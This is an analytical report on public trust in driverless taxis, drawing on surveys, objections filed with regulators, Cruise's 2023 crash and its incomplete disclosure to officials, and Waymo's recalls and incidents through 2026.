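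More worryingly, about one in five Americans in the Heartbeat survey said they would step out in front of a driverless car more readily than one with a human driver. Riders were roughly three times as likely as non-riders to say so, which implies that about half of riders would. This could be sensible if the cars give way more reliably than human drivers do, but it is dangerous if a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop or mistakes a car with driver assistance for a robotaxi. The selection effect applies here too, since riders may have been bolder around the cars from the start.

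Other answers suggest that riders' trust has limits. Riders were just as likely as non-riders to want a way to take manual control if something went wrong, and to want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. JD Power found in 2024 that if prices were the same, riders would choose a robotaxi when they wanted to have a private conversation, but a human-driven service in an area they did not know well.

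Repeated riding could therefore plausibly lead people to trust the cars too much, but researchers have not measured this directly. They would have to follow passengers over dozens of rides and compare what passengers think the car can handle with what it actually can. Single-ride studies cannot do this. Wang and colleagues did not let participants use their phones, so they could not see whether people stopped paying attention to the road. Regular riders may also have been hard to find. In 2024, JD Power concluded that people still used robotaxis mainly as a novelty.

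### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how riding in a robotaxi affects trust by choosing at random who gets a ride. They would recruit adults who live in a city with robotaxis but have never ridden in one, sampling from a list of addresses to include people who would never volunteer for a robotaxi study. Before any rides, everyone would take a general transport survey that included questions about trust in robotaxis.

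Half the participants would then get a free robotaxi trip, and the other half, the control group, a free trip of the same length in a taxi with a human driver. Both groups would get something free, take a ride and answer the same questions twice, so none of these could explain a difference between them. If a regulator suspended the robotaxi service halfway through, both groups would hear about it too.

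An independent survey firm should ask identically worded questions the next day, a month later and six months later. Participants should also predict how the car would cope with roadworks, heavy rain and emergency vehicles, which would show whether riding makes their trust more accurate or simply higher. Some should get ten rides instead of one, to test for habituation. At the end, everyone could choose between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi at the same price.

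The researchers would have to compare everyone offered a robotaxi ride with everyone in the control group, including people who turned the ride down and people whose ride went badly. Dropping those who refused would reintroduce the selection effect.

Suppose that 34% of the control group are confident, as in JD Power's sample of non-riders in robotaxi cities, and that the researchers want to detect a 12-point effect. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is:

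(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 0.12² ≈ 258

Some people offered a robotaxi ride will decline it, which reduces the average effect across the group and means the study needs more participants. If a fifth decline, the average effect falls from 12 points to 9.6, and each group needs 401 people. If a fifth of all participants also skip the final survey, the researchers must start with 502 people in each group, or 1,004 in all. If half of those offered a ride declined, the effect would fall to six points, and each group would need about 1,000 people even before anyone dropped out.

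The basic comparison would require the researchers to offer 502 free robotaxi rides, about a thousandth of what Waymo provides in a week. Testing the effect of ten rides would require a third group at least as large as each of the first two.

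## What do people who share the street with robotaxis but do not ride think?

Most people in a city with robotaxis have never ridden in one, but they drive behind the cars and cross the road in front of them. These non-riders trust robotaxis much less than riders do, though apparently more than Americans who live far from any service. Many of their objections are about jobs, traffic and who gets to decide, so better driving would not resolve them.

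### Los Angeles County: safe from harassment, less safe from crashes

Between February and May 2026, the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County for its LABarometer, a regular study of local life. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service such as Waymo in the past year, compared with 28% who had used Uber or Lyft. The survey also asked how safe people felt from accidents and from harassment in each form of transport. These are the shares who answered "safe" or "very safe":

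| Form of transport | From accidents or injuries | From harassment or crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private vehicle | 27% | Ranked first |
| Metro | 23% | 6% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Uber or Lyft | 12% | 17% |
| Driverless taxi | 9% | 23% |

The two rankings are exact opposites when private vehicles are excluded. This is probably because people fear harassment from strangers, and a train has the most strangers while a robotaxi has none. Removing the driver takes away someone who might harass a passenger, but also the person passengers rely on to avoid a crash.

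The 9% figure needs careful interpretation. The three-point gap with Uber and Lyft is not statistically significant, so robotaxis may be tied with them for last place. Residents also gave low ratings to every form of transport, including their own cars. Some residents may trust the software but worry about how other drivers will react to it.

Women account for almost all of the difference in harassment ratings. Among women, 21% felt safe from harassment in a driverless taxi and 13% in an Uber or Lyft. Men's ratings were nearly the same for both, at 25% and 23%.

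Most women surveyed for the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report were more concerned about the safety of robotaxi technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver. The share was 56% in areas that Waymo serves and 69% elsewhere. The report, which Kothari describes in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, is a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers published in January 2026.

### Does living near the cars raise trust?

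People in cities with robotaxis tend to view them more favourably. In the same survey, 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Thirty percent of parents in those areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

Riders account for only part of the 18-point gap in support for robotaxis being legal. Even if one in ten people in the served areas had ridden and all of them wanted robotaxis to be legal, support among everyone else would be about 47%, 13 points higher than in areas without Waymo.

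In J.D. Power's 2024 survey, 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident about riding in one, compared with 20% of non-riders nationally, a similar gap of 14 points. A year earlier, 27% of non-riders were comfortable sharing the road with robotaxis. This does not necessarily mean that confidence rose, because the earlier question was about sharing the road rather than riding, and the 2024 survey covered three more cities.

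The largest gap comes from the San Francisco Bay Area, where Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in the wild*, surveyed 811 residents who had encountered the cars. Sixty-one percent trusted them to be safe, which the researchers call 4.7 times the national rate of 13%. But 376 of the respondents were passengers, a far larger share than in the general population. Among passengers, 82% trusted the cars, compared with 43 to 45% of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. If only 5% of the sample had ridden, as in Los Angeles County, the overall figure would be about 46%.

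That is still more than three times the national rate, but living near the cars may not be the cause. Companies have good reason to launch in places with mild weather, friendly state laws and plenty of people who can afford a taxi. Better-off people also like driverless cars more. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 44% of people with family incomes of at least $100,000 were enthusiastic about them, compared with 26% of those below $50,000. People also choose where to live, and the Bay Area attracts those who like new technology. Guirado and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

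#### San Francisco over two years

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that San Francisco voters' support for driverless passenger services rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. Because the polls covered the same city, differences between cities can't explain the change. GrowSF is a local political group that welcomes the cars, but the question was neutral and the 23-point rise is far too large to be due to chance.

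National opinion moved much less over the same period. The share of people in AAA's surveys who were afraid fell by only seven points between 2023 and 2025. These surveys asked different questions from those in San Francisco, but the city seems to have warmed to robotaxis in a way the country did not. This is the best evidence so far that living among robotaxis can make people like them more.

However, the starting point was unusually bad. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) notes that incidents involving Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, had fed scepticism. By July 2025, Cruise had left the streets, so voters were mostly judging Waymo. Some voters had ridden in robotaxis, so it is hard to separate the effect of riding from the effect of seeing the cars every day.

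GrowSF surveyed different voters in each poll, so its polls cannot confirm its conclusion that good performance had won over the most vocal critics. A better study would survey the same residents before a launch and a year or two later, along with residents of a similar city without a launch.

Support can also be lukewarm. In 2026, the San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters about self-driving cars. According to Mass Transit, a trade magazine that carried the story, 42% called the cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% chose mixed feelings. Many of the voters who support letting the cars operate probably have mixed feelings about them.

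### What do people object to?

When California was deciding whether to let companies charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, residents wrote to the Public Utilities Commission. Nordhoff (2024), in *Resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 328 of these comments and counted how often each objection came up. These were some of the most common or most relevant:

| Objection | Mentions |
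| --- | --- |
| Residents had too little say | 96 |
| The cars endanger the public | 80 |
| They block traffic, including emergency vehicles | 78 |
| They hold back public transport, walking and cycling | 62 |
| They add empty miles, emissions and car dependence | 56 |
| Nobody is accountable when they do harm | 46 |
| They record people without consent | 31 |
| They cost jobs and harm the economy | 25 |

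People who write to a regulator are not typical residents. Nordhoff also set out to study resistance, so the analysis leaves out the benefits these writers mentioned. The counts show which objections opponents raise, but not how many San Franciscans share them.

#### Pedestrian safety

One commenter said that while walking at night with a partner, they had to hurry out of the way of a driverless car that failed to slow down for them. Others missed the eye contact and hand gestures that people use to check whether a driver has seen them. A blind resident feared that a car might hit them and their guide dog at a crossing.

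Many Americans also worry about walking near driverless cars. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 27% said they would feel safe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 65% in a city without them. When asked which car was safer to meet at a crosswalk, 61% chose one with an average human driver and 11% chose the driverless one. But only 19% said their city or town had driverless taxis, so most were imagining these situations.

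Many people who have encountered robotaxis still worry about malfunctions. In the Bay Area, Guirado and colleagues found this concern among 63% of pedestrians and cyclists and 45% of passengers. About 55% of each group worried about unpredictable human behaviour.

#### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 incidents with driverless cars in six months, according to KALW (2023), a local radio station. Some cars had driven through emergency tape and others had blocked firehouse driveways. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles." CTIF's *Self driving AI powered taxis keep interfering with fire scenes in California* describes one car that stopped with a tyre on a fire hose and another that forced a fire engine heading to a burning building to reverse out of a one-way street.

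Similar problems occurred in Austin on March 1, 2026, after a gunman killed three people and injured 15. A widely shared video showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance, which had to take another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer drove the car into a garage within two minutes of reaching it, and that the ambulance service saw no significant effect on patient care.

The video did not show a second problem, which may have been harder. Minutes later, four or five Waymos stood at a nearby junction with ambulances backing up behind them, according to The Austin Chronicle. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, but the cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

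Austin has recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses and cars that ignored police directions. Without the number of miles driven, that total is a poor guide to how often problems occur. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may also not appear in a crash report, so the fire chief's complaint could be valid even if the cars have a good collision record.

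#### Traffic and neighbourhood nuisance

Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, has mixed feelings about robotaxis because of what happened with Uber and Lyft. Those companies promised to reduce congestion, but the county's transportation authority found that they accounted for two-thirds of the growth in traffic between 2010 and 2016. Robotaxis drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Lorinc reports in the magazine Western City that some experts expect vehicle travel to increase as robotaxi use grows.

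The public is much less certain. In YouGov's poll, 28% expected driverless cars to make congestion worse and 25% expected them to improve it. More people expected the cars to help the environment (26%) than to harm it (18%), so the environmental objection seems to matter far more to people who write to regulators than to everyone else.

Streetsblog California (2025) reported that Santa Monica residents have complained of noise at all hours and of Waymos parked overnight on public streets. People who live near a depot or a spot where the cars often park put up with the noise even if they never use the service.

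#### Surveillance

Robotaxi cameras film pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, have not agreed to a privacy policy. One commenter in Nordhoff's study objected that there was "no way to escape" the cameras. Another feared that police could pass the footage to states that prosecute people for seeking abortions.

It is unclear how widely people share these fears. YouGov found that 15% of Americans see less privacy as a disadvantage of a driverless taxi, while 26% see more privacy as an advantage. But YouGov asked about riding, and many people were probably glad to have no driver listening, so the results don't show how they feel about a passing car filming them.

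#### Jobs

In YouGov's poll, 59% named job loss for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, which tied with technical malfunctions as the most common answer. A national study by UC San Diego found that about 85% of Americans expected widespread driverless cars to eliminate jobs in ride-hailing and delivery, and more than 46% thought the cars would widen the income gap.

Jobs came up only 25 times in the comments to California's regulator. YouGov's respondents could tick job loss on a list, but the commenters had to think of it themselves. Many people may agree that drivers will lose work, even if that is not their main reason for opposing the cars.

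People can also expect job losses without opposing driverless taxis. In YouGov's poll, people with family incomes of at least $100,000 were more likely than those below $50,000 to name job loss (65% against 56%), but also much more likely to support driverless taxis in their own city or town (44% against 27%). Some of them presumably accept that other people will lose their jobs.

### Protests, union campaigns and vandalism

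Taxi drivers have more at stake because robotaxis threaten their income. In the summer of 2024, drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's heavily discounted robotaxis were taking their customers, and a local taxi company asked the authorities to limit the service. Passengers' confidence in the cars made the competition worse. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed mostly Wuhan residents, and most respondents (about 60%) had ridden in an autonomous taxi. About 66% agreed that the taxis were safe, and 5% disagreed. Only 36% would keep using the service if it cost as much as a traditional taxi or slightly more, which suggests that the drivers were right to focus on price.

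Taxi workers in San Diego began campaigning before Waymo carried its first passengers there. Mikhail Hussein, president of United Taxi Workers of San Diego, wanted "a real debate" before the city handed over its streets, according to Times of San Diego (2026). Council member Sean Elo-Rivera argued that working-class drivers face endless rules while a company like Waymo gets a 20-day desk review. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) reported that the city's transit board then filed a protest with the Public Utilities Commission.

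The campaign began with concern about drivers' jobs, but campaigners could soon also cite the way the cars drove. In September 2026, the city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reports that transport officials renewed the demand in November, after California's freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

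Unions disagree about robotaxis. Unions that represent drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter limits in California. But Olga Miranda, who led a San Francisco local of the Service Employees International Union, supported the expansion the state approved in August 2023, according to Fox Business' *San Francisco robotaxi expansion approved by California Public Utilities Commission*.

Some opponents disable or damage the cars. In San Francisco, activists found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A crowd in the city's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. In December 2026, the news site InsideEVs reported that a man in Denver had been throwing eggs at Waymo's cars for months.

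These acts are poor evidence of how much the public trusts the cars. The cone protesters were making a political argument about who controls the streets. The Los Angeles protesters were angry about immigration policy, and the cars happened to be nearby. An empty car owned by a large company is also an easy target, because there is no driver who could be hurt or fight back.

### Replies from operators and disabled people

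Waymo's main reply is that its cars crash less than human drivers. For emergencies, it offers training to first responders and publishes a guide for police. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer transport, pointed out that the officer in Austin could get in and move the car, which would not have been possible four years earlier. That is progress, but moving the car still takes an officer away from the emergency.

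Brad Templeton, the former Google car consultant, responds to the complaint about traffic by saying that a city could limit how many robotaxis enter a busy area or require them to carry several passengers, and the software would follow those rules. Cities would need the power to set such rules, which San Diego is asking for and Texas took away from its cities in 2017.

On the loss of driving jobs, Templeton observes that elevators once had operators too. The comparison may hold in the long run, but it does little for a driver who is losing customers now. Jama Ali, a San Diego cab driver, told KPBS (2025) that robotaxis cannot easily replace the human connection, such as telling tourists where to go. Passengers are divided on the value of that connection, with 34% in YouGov's poll counting the lack of social interaction as an advantage and 27% as a disadvantage.

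Robotaxis offer people who cannot drive something that a better bus service might not. Chris Justl, who heads Epilepsy Foundation Texas, described them as "a new pathway to safe, independent travel" in an announcement by Waymo (2026). The foundation is a Waymo partner, but its point holds regardless, because a medical condition can suddenly leave a person unable to drive.

Removing the driver gives some people with access needs independence, but others have objected. Nordhoff counted 32 mentions of inaccessible design, including one from an older resident who would need a person to help them into the car and fasten the seat belt.

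### The machine, the company and its effects

Seven of Nordhoff's categories, with 251 mentions, are about how robotaxis drive and the danger they pose. Most of those objections would disappear if the cars never crashed, never stalled and always gave way to ambulances. Another eleven categories, with 425 mentions, are about privacy, jobs, the environment, the shape of the city, or how companies and regulators behave, and better driving would leave most of those objections in place. Some complaints about accountability would matter less if the cars never hurt anyone, but the second group would still be larger if all 46 of them were moved to the first.

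Better robotaxis could even strengthen some objections, because they would take more passengers from taxi drivers and perhaps from buses, and a larger fleet would put more cameras on the street. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) sets out the position of climate campaigners in San Diego who want safer streets and better public transport. Even a perfect robotaxi could not give them this, because it is still a car.

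This may help explain who changed their minds in San Francisco. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons in 2025, the most common answer, given by 30%, was that the cars drive more safely than people. Good driving could have won over voters who had doubted the technology. The 29% who were still opposed may include more people who dislike the company or its effects, but GrowSF did not ask them for their reasons.

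The two kinds of objection can also reinforce each other. In *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles*, researchers interviewed 32 people who had encountered Uber's test cars on the street. Those who thought well of Uber's brand tended to trust the cars more. Pedestrians cannot inspect the software, so they may have to judge the car by their opinion of the company.

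## What do crashes, breakdowns and concealment do to trust?

Crashes involving driverless cars get far more attention than ordinary ones, but few have clearly changed national opinion. Their effect on regulators is easier to see. Cruise, once Waymo's main US rival, lost its California permits three weeks after a crash that a human driver had started, partly because the company left out information when it described the crash.

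### Why bad news may count for more

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Events that destroy trust, such as accidents and lies, tend to be specific and visible, whereas good performance often means that nothing happened. People also give bad news more weight than good news and tend to find its sources more credible. Once they distrust an organisation, they may avoid the contact that could change their minds.

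News outlets don't report the half a million robotaxi rides that pass uneventfully each week, but they did report the death of a cat. A driverless car ran over KitKat, a well-loved nine-year-old cat, in San Francisco in October 2025. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla competes with Waymo, commented on the death, and Paoletto still mentioned it 13 months later in an article about freeways.

Slovic asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events at a nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each would change their trust in the people running it. The bad events had much larger effects than the good ones. The only good event with a strong effect was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal power to shut the plant down.

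Some of this asymmetry is sound reasoning. Suppose a passenger is unsure whether a robotaxi has a collision once in 39,000 rides, which is roughly Waymo's California rate, or ten times as often. If the passenger's own car then has a collision, the odds that it is the more dangerous kind rise tenfold. The number of uneventful rides, *n*, that would cancel this out is given by:

10 × ((1 − 10/39,000) / (1 − 1/39,000))ⁿ = 1, so *n* ≈ 10,000

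A news story about someone else's collision is much weaker evidence. At one collision per 39,000 rides, a company that gives 500,000 rides a week would have about 13 collisions a week, most of them minor. People learn almost nothing about whether the cars are safe from hearing about one of them, but it may affect their trust as much as stronger evidence would.

Prior opinions also affect how people respond to events. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed Britons about genetically modified food. Bad events had a larger effect than good ones overall, but supporters and opponents tended to interpret events to fit their existing beliefs. The bias towards bad news was clearest among undecided people. If this holds for robotaxis, a crash would do the most damage among people like the 26% who told AAA in 2025 that they were unsure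 about self-driving vehicles.

### Do people blame software more than a human driver?

In most experiments, people judge an automated car more harshly than a human driver for the same crash. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) ran four experiments in which about 1,000 people read about crashes in cars where a human and an automated system shared the driving. When the automation caused the crash, participants assigned more blame, thought the crash was worse and wanted more compensation for the victim than when the human did. Their stronger negative feelings about crashes caused by automation explained part of the difference.

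One possible defence is that some situations are unusually hard for a computer. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people assigned less blame when a situation seemed difficult, but still blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers.

People may hold an automated car responsible even when somebody else caused the crash. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which about 4,100 people considered collisions that were not the automated car's fault. Participants paid more attention to that car than they would have to an ordinary one. They were then more likely to imagine how it could have avoided the crash, and judged its maker more liable.

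*Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite in some cases. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the human more.

This leniency may not extend to driverless taxis, which have no safety driver for the public to hold responsible. But these experiments measure blame for imaginary crashes, and a person could blame a company heavily for one crash and still feel safe in its cars.

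### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

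Both the human and the machine had failed, as in Awad and colleagues' scenarios. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

The share of Americans who told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. If both surveys had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the change is roughly four points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

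The death in Tempe probably contributed to the increase in fear in 2018. But five days later, a Tesla driver died in California while using the company's driver-assistance system, and AAA's respondents may not have distinguished between the two technologies. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, with no event of similar prominence to explain it. If the late-2017 result was unusually low for some other reason, part of the 2018 increase was only a return to normal.

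AAA found almost the same level of fear a year later, 71%. Greg Brannon, who led AAA's automotive research, suggested that people were paying close attention to incidents involving the cars but might also simply fear the unknown, according to Insurance Journal. In the same survey, 53% said they would be comfortable in a low-speed driverless vehicle at an airport or theme park, but only 19% would put their children or other relatives in a fully self-driving car. Fear had fallen to 55% by 2022, but AAA had changed its survey method, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was real.

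The next large increase in fear came almost nine months before Cruise's crash, which weakens the idea that robotaxi crashes drive this series. Fear rose by 13 points to 68% in a survey AAA conducted from January 13 to 17, 2023. Brannon blamed the rise on crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology already in their cars, according to Automotive Fleet. In AAA's first survey after the Cruise crash, fear was two points lower.

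### How Cruise lost its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman on Market Street in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but it also hit her and stopped on top of her. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after some crashes. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

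The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The collision came days after the state allowed the company to charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco.

#### What regulators learned, and when

After the October crash, Cruise told journalists that the human driver of another car had hit the woman and that the robotaxi had braked hard. It left out that the robotaxi had then dragged her, which most human drivers would not have done because they would have known someone was under the car. Cruise could have explained both parts of the crash, but it kept using the same statement after employees had watched video of the dragging.

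On October 3, Cruise employees met officials from the DMV, NHTSA and the city. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, later concluded that the employees had tried to show the full video and relied on it instead of explaining what happened. Internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly, and the employees did not mention the dragging. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the DMV meeting. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

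The DMV gave a different account of the meeting. It said that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. But even by the law firm's account, the officials left without knowing about the dragging, the most important fact about the software's performance. Cruise's employees could easily have told them.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The same day, the Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver. Within two days, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

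#### The cost of leaving something out

In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Quinn Emanuel did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. In its report, which Cruise released in January 2024, it blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

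Other authorities then penalised the company. Cruise agreed to pay the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. By then Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service, which must have made it harder to compete.

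Cruise had a software update ready about a month after the crash, but could not repair its relationship with regulators as quickly. The case was a failure of integrity as well as ability, because officials depend on companies for video, mileage and crash reports. If a company leaves the worst fact out of one report, officials have reason to doubt its others, including those that show good driving.

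In a 2004 study of trust repair, *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed people a job interview with an applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. When the error looked like incompetence, an apology restored more trust than a denial. When it looked deliberate, a believable denial worked better, because an apology confirmed the dishonesty. People tend to treat even one lie as a sign of character, though they can see one mistake as an exception. By disclosing only part of what happened, Cruise gave up the chance to apologise for a technical failure, and the video meant that no denial would be believed.

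#### Did people hold it against Waymo?

There was reason to expect that they would. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise more from an algorithm's mistakes than from a person's. After reading that one US state's algorithm had made errors with disability benefits, participants expected another state's algorithm to fail too. They generalised less when a human official had made the errors.

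Polls show no lasting harm to Waymo. The 23-point rise in San Francisco voters' support for driverless passenger services was measured from a poll taken just before the crash, and JD Power's national confidence index barely changed between 2023 and 2024. Support could still have dropped in late 2023 and recovered before the next poll. Waymo may even have benefited from the comparison after Cruise left, because San Franciscans could see its cars every day and judge them separately.

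### Waymo's incidents in 2025 and 2026

Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. A robotaxi recall usually covers every car that runs the faulty software, so the number of cars recalled reflects the size of the fleet more than the seriousness of the fault. Waymo owns the cars and can update them itself, and it often does so before filing the recall.

| Filed | Cars | Fault | Remedy at the time of filing |
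| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | Released in November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | Complete |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into standing water on faster roads | Interim measures |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Complete |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | In development; no freeway driving meanwhile |
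| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police directing traffic | Complete |

The first row comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and news coverage of the recall. The number of cars in the flooding recall comes from Waymo's notice to NHTSA. On April 20, 2026, an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, and Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

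#### The San Francisco power cut

When much of San Francisco lost power on December 20, 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars blocked junctions. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests had caused delays.

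Waymo suspended the service that evening, resumed it the next day and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts. The event showed residents a failure that human drivers rarely produce, because people who handle a dark junction badly do not all wait for the same support team. A fleet with a very low crash rate could still stop all at once and block a city, so residents have to judge its reliability in an emergency separately from its collision record.

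#### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. In a software release dated August 20, 2025, it changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and some then calculated that they were in the way of the bus they had stopped for.

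NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 17 and decided on a recall on December 2. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report. The district asked the company to stop operating while buses picked up and dropped off children, and on November 24 an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo responded publicly with the recall. "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing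 when our behavior should be better", it said in a statement (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

The incidents continued, and the NTSB is investigating two from January 12 and 14, 2026, one involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy for 2,895 cars was adequate, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it was complete.

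That does not prove that the update had no effect. The fault was widespread for about two months before the update, and roughly nine months of school followed it. The later count could therefore be four times as high even if the cars were breaking the law slightly less often, and the fleet also grew. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Someone must record and report a violation before a citation is issued, so there could have been violations that were never cited.

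A parent in Austin may care less about the rate than about Waymo's assurance. The company told the district that it had dealt with the problem, but its cars kept passing school buses. Waymo may have believed what it said, which makes this very different from Cruise's omission. But a company that announces a fix too early has less credibility when it announces the next one.

#### A child in Santa Monica

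On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation. The company said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model, it estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

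If the model is right, the software made the child's injuries much less severe. But the comparison is with a hypothetical driver, and Waymo built the model. As in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, many people would instead compare the car with a better version of itself, perhaps one that slowed down more because children were arriving at school. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. Unlike Cruise, Waymo reported the contact promptly, so officials could focus on how the car drove.

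#### The freeway order

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, and again in the autumn after the company had released a remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

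Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. By June 29, it had updated all its driverless cars to recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help cars that had entered a construction zone. The company began returning to freeways on June 25, before the update had reached the whole fleet.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, followed by three on November 9. The three cars that prompted the California order entered a closure near Burlingame on November 5, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), so the November 9 incidents appear to be separate. Rivers also reports that each recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently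 the whole fleet.

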